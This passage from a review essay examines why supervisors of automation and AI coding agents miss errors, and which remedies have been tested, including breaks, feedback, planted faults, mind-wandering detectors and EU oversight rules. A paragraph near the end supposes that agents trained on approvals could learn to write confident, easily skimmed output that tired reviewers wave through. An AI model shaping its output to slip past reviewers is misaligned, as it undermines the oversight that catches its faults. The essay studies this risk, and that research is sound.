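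Others think the main problem is overload. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, had 60 people do three Python tasks. They compared unaided work with three forms of help from the same AI model: suggestions within the code, a chat window, and a more structured way of giving instructions. AI help made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. But it also gave them code to check and repair, and this burden partly accounted for a rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

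Fan and colleagues estimated this burden, which they call *verification load*, from failed runs, the time before the code first ran, how much people rewrote, their pauses and how often they switched between activities. These measures don't rely on people's own impressions, but they are ambiguous. A pause may mean that someone is struggling, thinking carefully or daydreaming, and in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who caught defects spent less of their time typing. Fan and colleagues controlled which kind of AI help people got but not the verification load itself, so something else, such as the difficulty of the code, could have raised both the load and the fatigue. The experiment covered little more than one session.

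*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased people's workload when they were trying to understand existing code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. It suggests that they had to both understand the code and compare the AI's explanation with their own. Fan and colleagues found a lower workload with AI help, but the AI in their experiment wrote code that people would otherwise have had to write. Someone who only has to read code may save less effort and still have to check the AI.

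Feeling responsible for an AI's output can add to a supervisor's load. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one practitioner said their work had become harder and described going through the AI's output "line by line" because they were accountable for it, which is close to the opposite of complacency. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) adds that each new attempt to get a usable answer from an AI interrupts the engineer's train of thought.

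The best-known evidence for overload outside programming is a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers, which Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", a kind of mental fatigue. The design agency Big Medium reports that workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight had 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload than those whose tools needed little.

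These figures show that the complaint is fairly common, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. The survey defined the fatigue as resulting from too much use or oversight of AI, so anyone who answered yes also had to accept that explanation. People are not very good at telling what causes their own mental states, as the research on thought probes showed. Workers who supervise many AI tools may also have more demanding jobs in general.

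Hallsworth points out in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that one person can have too little to do and too much to check on the same day. A developer might have nothing to do for twenty minutes while an agent works, and then receive more code than they can read before lunch. The pilots' minds wandered mostly when they were free, so the developer is probably more likely to daydream during the wait. They are more likely to skim while reading the code.

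Having too much to check can also make it hard to stay vigilant. Suppose an agent delivers 2,000 lines of code with two faults in them, and a reviewer spends three seconds on each line. Reading it all takes 100 minutes, almost as long as Mackworth's two-hour watch, and the signals are rarer than his were. If the reviewer's mind wanders while they keep moving down the page, they may not take in a faulty line. A reviewer who skims to avoid this will miss faults because they are not reading closely. Overload and lapses of vigilance can therefore both lead a reviewer to miss faults in the same code, and the number missed will not show which was responsible.

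### What a direct test would measure

To find out how much mind wandering matters, researchers would have to ask people what they are thinking about while they supervise an agent. Some participants should supervise without being asked, so that researchers can see whether the questions themselves make people more careful. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) came close to this by collecting people's thoughts during real conversations with AI, but it was not designed to measure how often their minds wandered.

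Researchers could have programmers supervise the same agent by watching it live, approving its commands or reviewing its finished code. They would plant faults that vary in how obvious they are and how long they stay in view. They would probe people just after they passed a fault, before they learned whether they had missed it, because knowing that can change their answer. Eye tracking would show whether they had looked at the faulty line, and the agent's records would show whether they had opened the file.

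Two more measurements would help separate the explanations. Researchers could first give people a surprise memory test on what had been on the screen, including details unrelated to the fault. They could then show people the code they had approved, tell them it contained a fault and ask them to find it. Someone who still couldn't find it probably lacked the skill, or needed more time than the task allowed.

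If decoupling causes the misses, supervisors should miss faults on lines they looked at, report that their minds were elsewhere, remember little of those lines, and find the fault easily once they know it exists. Complacent supervisors should open fewer files as the agent's run of good work gets longer, even when they are rested and have plenty of time. Overloaded supervisors should report being on task and miss more faults when they have more to read. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to vary the agent's reliability and the amount of work separately.

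The hardest part would be keeping people from becoming suspicious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, one unexpected failure was enough to make a participant look for traps, so each person should probably get only one planted fault. The study would therefore have to be large. If people were off task 30 percent of the time, and caught 40 percent of faults when on task and 25 percent when off task, it would need about 350 people for each kind of supervision to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

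## Which remedies follow from each view, and which have been tested

Until someone runs such a study, employers have to choose remedies without knowing why their supervisors miss errors. A remedy for one cause can make another worse. For example, extra work can reduce mind wandering but draw attention away from the gauges.

### What each view implies

If decoupling causes most of the misses, supervisors need regular work that makes them take in the display, or a device that detects when their minds have wandered. Pressing a button now and then is not enough, since the drone volunteers had to acknowledge every maneuver and their minds still wandered often. Tasks such as writing down what the pressure will be in five minutes seem more promising, because an operator can hardly do them out of habit.

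Depletion theory implies shorter watches and rest, because another demanding task would use up more of the same resources. If monotony causes the decline, a change of task should also work. On the opportunity-cost account, supervisors may not need to stop at all if watching becomes more worthwhile.

A rested and alert supervisor may still see no reason to check a machine that seldom fails, so the remedy for complacency is to change what people learn about the machine. In the 1993 flight experiment, people monitored the program better when its reliability varied, but nobody would deliberately make a real autopilot less reliable. Planted test faults might give supervisors a similar experience without any real failure.

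A system can also show how uncertain it is about each result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends such confidence scores. Suppose a program gets 100 of 10,000 invoices wrong and marks 500 invoices as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. A reviewer can find those 60 by checking only the marked invoices, a twentieth of the total. But the other 40 errors are in unmarked invoices, which the reviewer now has a reason to skip.

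Explanations can also make decisions worse. The EDPS paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, some with a program's recommendations. Their choices became less accurate when the program was wrong and gave a simple explanation.

### Telling people how well they are doing

The largest of the recent trials, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested feedback in three experiments. Students saw a character flash about once a second and pressed a key if it was a zero, but not if it was a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. After every 90 characters the task paused for ten seconds, and students in the feedback group saw an accuracy score while the others saw only a countdown.

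In the first experiment, 595 students did the task for nine minutes. The researchers divided each fall in sensitivity by how much the change varied from person to person. From the first block to the last, the fall was 0.60 without feedback and close to zero with it. Part of this difference arose because students did better after seeing their first score. From the second block to the last, sensitivity fell by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. In a second experiment, 99 students did the task for 18 minutes, and sensitivity fell by 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it.

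The third experiment found no benefit from feedback. Its 281 students at the University of Notre Dame got feedback throughout the 18 minutes, only in the first half, or never, and performance declined about equally in all three groups. These students had scored much higher on reasoning tests than those in the first experiment. In an unplanned analysis, feedback helped the students with the lowest reasoning scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. Perhaps people who reason well already notice when they are slipping. But the third experiment also took place at a different university, so something else about the students or the setting may explain the result.

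All the students had the same pauses, so extra rest cannot explain why feedback worked in the first two experiments. The researchers take this as evidence against depletion, but acknowledge that depletion could still fit the results if feedback led students to put a larger share of a shrinking supply of mental resources into the task. The feedback may not need to be accurate, since earlier studies found that false feedback also helps. The researchers did not ask students about mind wandering in any of the three experiments.

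Feedback is hard to provide in real work. The experimenters knew where every zero was, but nobody in a power station knows how many small faults an operator has overlooked. To give feedback, an employer would have to audit the work afterwards or deliberately introduce faults.

### Breaks and changes of task

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break restored detection completely. Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki tested a three-minute break in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (2025) and also asked people whether they were on task. Halfway through the digit task, 15 of their 45 students watched a film of landscapes, 17 switched to a Stroop task (naming the ink color of words that may spell a different color), and 13 carried on without a break.

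Accuracy fell significantly only among the students who continued without a break. Their accuracy fell significantly more than that of the students who changed task (p = .042), but the evidence that the film helped was weaker (p = .10). The students without a break also did three extra minutes of the digit task, which may explain some of the difference.

Off-task thoughts became more common in all three groups, and neither kind of break measurably slowed the increase. If growing mind wandering were the main reason accuracy falls, a break that preserved accuracy should also have kept people's thoughts on the task. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on mind wandering, but the result is still evidence that much of the decline has another cause.

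The result does not refute decoupling, which concerns what people take in while their minds are elsewhere. Students were right 94 percent of the time just before reporting that they were on task and 89 percent just before reporting that they were off task. With a gap this small, even a rise of 20 percentage points in off-task thought would lower overall accuracy by only 1 point.

The breaks had a significant benefit only in the moments before students reported being on task. Chen and colleagues suggest that a short break may not refocus someone whose mind has already wandered. But they analyzed on-task and mind-wandering moments separately and did not report testing whether the benefit differed between them.

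Rest and a change of task may also work differently. Chen and colleagues fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide whether to respond. After resting with a film, students gathered evidence for not responding to a 3 about as fast as before. After switching to the Stroop task, they gathered it more slowly, as students without a break did, but seemed to compensate by being more cautious. Chen and colleagues think monotony explains their results better than exhaustion does. But depletion theory would predict that only rest restores the speed at which people process what they see, as these results may suggest.

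*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) argues that employers should plan around the limits of attention because training and motivation cannot reliably overcome them. It cites a review that found performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in several monitoring jobs, including military and nuclear ones. Even experienced meditators eventually get worse. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decline but do not eliminate it. There is no agreed limit on how long someone should monitor without a break. A single limit would not suit every job, since the airline pilots who monitored a colleague showed no decline during their short flights.

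Frequent breaks are expensive. Three minutes of rest after every 15 minutes of watching would take up a sixth of a shift, so an employer would need about 20 percent more people to keep someone watching all the time. Each handover also puts someone on watch who has not seen the recent readings. The plant operators Bainbridge described needed at least 15 minutes to get a feel for the process, which is as long as a whole watch under this schedule.

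### Planted faults

Airport security already uses planted faults. According to EDPS, Threat Image Projection software adds fictitious threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, and screeners find out immediately whether they caught or missed each one. EDPS credits the software with keeping screeners attentive, but gives no figures on how many threats they catch with and without it. The example therefore shows that planting faults is practical in a routine job, but not how well it works.

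Planted faults should help somewhat, for three reasons. They make signals more common, which should make people more willing to report one. They make feedback possible because the correct answers are known. They also remind people that the system can fail. To find out which of these matters, researchers could give one group planted faults with feedback, another the same faults without feedback, and a third neither, then compare how well the groups catch a later fault that comes without warning.

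The planted faults might also distract reviewers. If one item in 10,000 has a real fault and an employer plants a fault in one item in 100, reviewers would see about 100 planted faults for every real one. They might learn what the planted ones look like, or come to treat every fault as a drill. If a reviewer misses a planted fault, someone also has to remove it before it reaches a customer.

Managers may be tempted to use the results to judge individuals, but with only five planted faults they would often mistake bad luck for inattention. A reviewer who normally catches 80 percent of faults has a 26 percent chance of catching three or fewer out of five. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney advises companies to plant errors in AI output and share the results anonymously with the whole team, which would make such mistakes less likely. Coney also proposes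 rotating reviews among teams and naming an "AI skeptic" each week, but the article mentions no trials of these ideas.

### Detecting a wandering mind

Planted faults test a supervisor only now and then, but a device that detected mind wandering could, in principle, warn them each time it happened. Researchers have trained programs to detect mind wandering using physical measurements and people's own reports of whether they were on task.

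Gouraud and colleagues reviewed the early attempts in 2017. The studies measured success with *kappa*, which is 0 when a detector does no better than chance and 1 when it is always right:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Detectors that used skin conductance or heart rate reached 0.22, and one that tracked readers' eyes reached 0.31. A detector that used brain signals did best, at 0.33, but people in that experiment were told when to attend to a bodily sensation and when to ignore it, which is not quite the same as mind wandering.

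These values are low. Suppose a supervisor is off task 30 percent of the time and a detector with a kappa of 0.33 raises the alarm equally often. Chance agreement would be 58 percent, so the detector would be right about 72 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a device that never raised the alarm. Only about 53 percent of the detector's alarms would be correct, and it would miss nearly half of the off-task moments.

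Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* tested 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets of brain signals, faces, eye movements or other bodily signals, always using people whose data was not used in training. For the best model on each dataset, about 35 to 61 percent of alarms were correct, except on one dataset, where 84 percent were. That dataset came from only 12 people, about a tenth of whom would have been in the test.

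In one of the eye-tracking datasets, people were off task about 31 percent of the time. In 100 moments, the best model would detect about 26 of the 31 off-task ones, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 43 of the other 69. In two other datasets that people recorded at home, the share of alarms that were correct was about the same as the share of off-task moments, so an alarm gave almost no information about whether someone was off task.

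Some earlier results looked much better because researchers had trained and tested their models on the same people. One such study reported a score of 88 percent, where chance is 50. On the same data, the benchmark's best model scored 59 percent when tested on new people. An employer could train a separate detector for each supervisor, but this would take many thought probes, and the employer might have to repeat the training when the work changed.

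Models in the benchmark also did better when they used recordings from just after people had reported mind wandering. The proposed explanation is that people behave differently when they return to what they missed, for example by rereading. But the on-task examples did not come from just after a report, so the models may partly have learned to recognize someone who had just answered a question. Either way, a detector that needs these later recordings would be too late to prevent a miss, though it might prompt a reviewer to reread the last page.

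All 14 datasets came from studies relevant to education, with activities such as watching lectures, reading or doing the digit task, and none came from people supervising machines. Gouraud and colleagues point out that stress, movement and temperature also affect heart rate and skin conductance, so signals that work in a laboratory may be useless in a cockpit.

Detectors are also intrusive. EEG headsets are costly and awkward to wear, and video of a face can reveal a person's identity, health and emotions. The benchmark paper recommends keeping the recordings on the user's own device. This protects them from being copied, but an employer could still ask how often someone's mind had wandered.

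Gouraud and colleagues suggest that mind wandering may relieve mental fatigue, so even with a perfect detector, interrupting every daydream could leave a supervisor more tired. They would prefer a system that intervenes only when the situation is risky. One way to intervene is *adaptive automation*, which changes how much of the work the machine does. Experiments that used measures of workload or vigilance to trigger such changes had encouraging results, but a system with a poor detector would often make changes when the supervisor was concentrating well.

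### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as some that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. An agent that writes ordinary business software would usually fall outside these rules.

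When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set August 2, 2026 as the date Article 14 would begin to apply to most high-risk systems, and August 2, 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organizations should therefore check the amended law before relying on either original date.

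Awareness of automation bias may help a supervisor decide how much to trust a system, but it is unlikely to prevent lapses that the supervisor does not notice. People can correct a lapse only once they realize that their attention has slipped, and the reading experiment described earlier showed that they often don't realize it, even when they are trying to. Programmers who reviewed an agent's code also missed most of the silent defects despite being warned.

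Knowing that lapses can go unnoticed is more useful before a shift than during it. A supervisor who expects them can arrange for a colleague to read the same file, or write down their own answer before looking at the system's. Both checks take time that the employer has to allow, so an on-screen warning is not enough.

EDPS makes more practical suggestions, though it says it is not interpreting the law. It warns that supervisors become less vigilant when errors are rare, and recommends training them with examples of the system's failures. It cites research in which experiencing such failures during training reduced automation bias. It also proposes "awareness checkpoints", such as a simulated anomaly or a quick question about what the system is doing. These could restore attention, much as thought probes may, but they interrupt the work.

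It also suggests having a second person review important decisions, either after the first reviewer or independently. If each reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84 percent. If both miss the same errors because they found the same fluent report convincing, the second reviewer catches nothing new. Sharpe and colleagues add that team members may each assume that someone else, or the AI, will catch a failure. Reviewers who work independently don't influence each other, but each may still rely on the other to be careful.

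Some failures of oversight have little to do with attention. EDPS describes a Polish employment service that used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisors had the authority to overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An advisor could therefore notice a mistake and still let it stand.

### Remedies proposed for AI agents

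Mitchell and colleagues list a wide range of remedies for people who supervise AI agents, but they describe no trials that compared supervision with and without them. In the table, "untested" marks proposals that they support only with arguments or related research. For the other proposals, the last column gives the closest evidence from other kinds of work.

| Proposal | What it involves | Evidence |
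|---|---|---|
| Commit first | Supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's | Tests with AI advice, not agents |
| Questions at risky moments | The system asks, for example, what evidence would change the supervisor's mind | Research on AI search, not agents |
| Limits on the agent | The agent needs approval only for decisions that require human judgment | Untested |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together | Untested |
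| Tracking reviews | Software looks for faster reviews or fewer disagreements | Untested |
| Tracking requests for evidence | Software checks whether supervisors ask for more information when the stakes rise | New and untested |
| Tracking the agent's style | Software checks whether the agent's output becomes easier to skim as the supervisor tires | New and untested |
| Planted errors | A missed error can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining | In use in baggage screening; no trial figures from EDPS |
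| Guardian agents | A second AI system alerts supervisors when their oversight gets worse | Untested |
| Practice without AI | Supervisors regularly do the underlying work themselves | Untested |
| Breaks and rotation | Supervisors rest or move between tasks | Small laboratory trial of a rest and a change of task |
| Separate roles | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work | Untested |

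Unlike breaks and planted errors, training supervisors to recognize when their attention is flagging depends on them noticing their own lapses, so it seems less promising for mind wandering.

Tracking how people review is inexpensive, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. People also adapt to what an employer measures, so a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a file open without reading it. Faster reviews don't necessarily show that someone is paying less attention, because people also speed up as they gain experience.

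The proposal to track the agent's style addresses another risk. Developers may train agents on supervisors' approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next review worse. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility but do not measure it.

Supervisors may resist some of these remedies. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so they might turn such features off if they could. More checking can cancel out the benefit of using an agent. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

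Sharpe and colleagues call for trials that compare rotation, adaptive automation and monitoring of operators with approaches meant to improve people's attention. Researchers running a trial with AI agents should also record how much of the supervisor's time each remedy takes. If planted errors double the time a review takes, for example, researchers should compare them with giving reviewers twice as long without planted errors.
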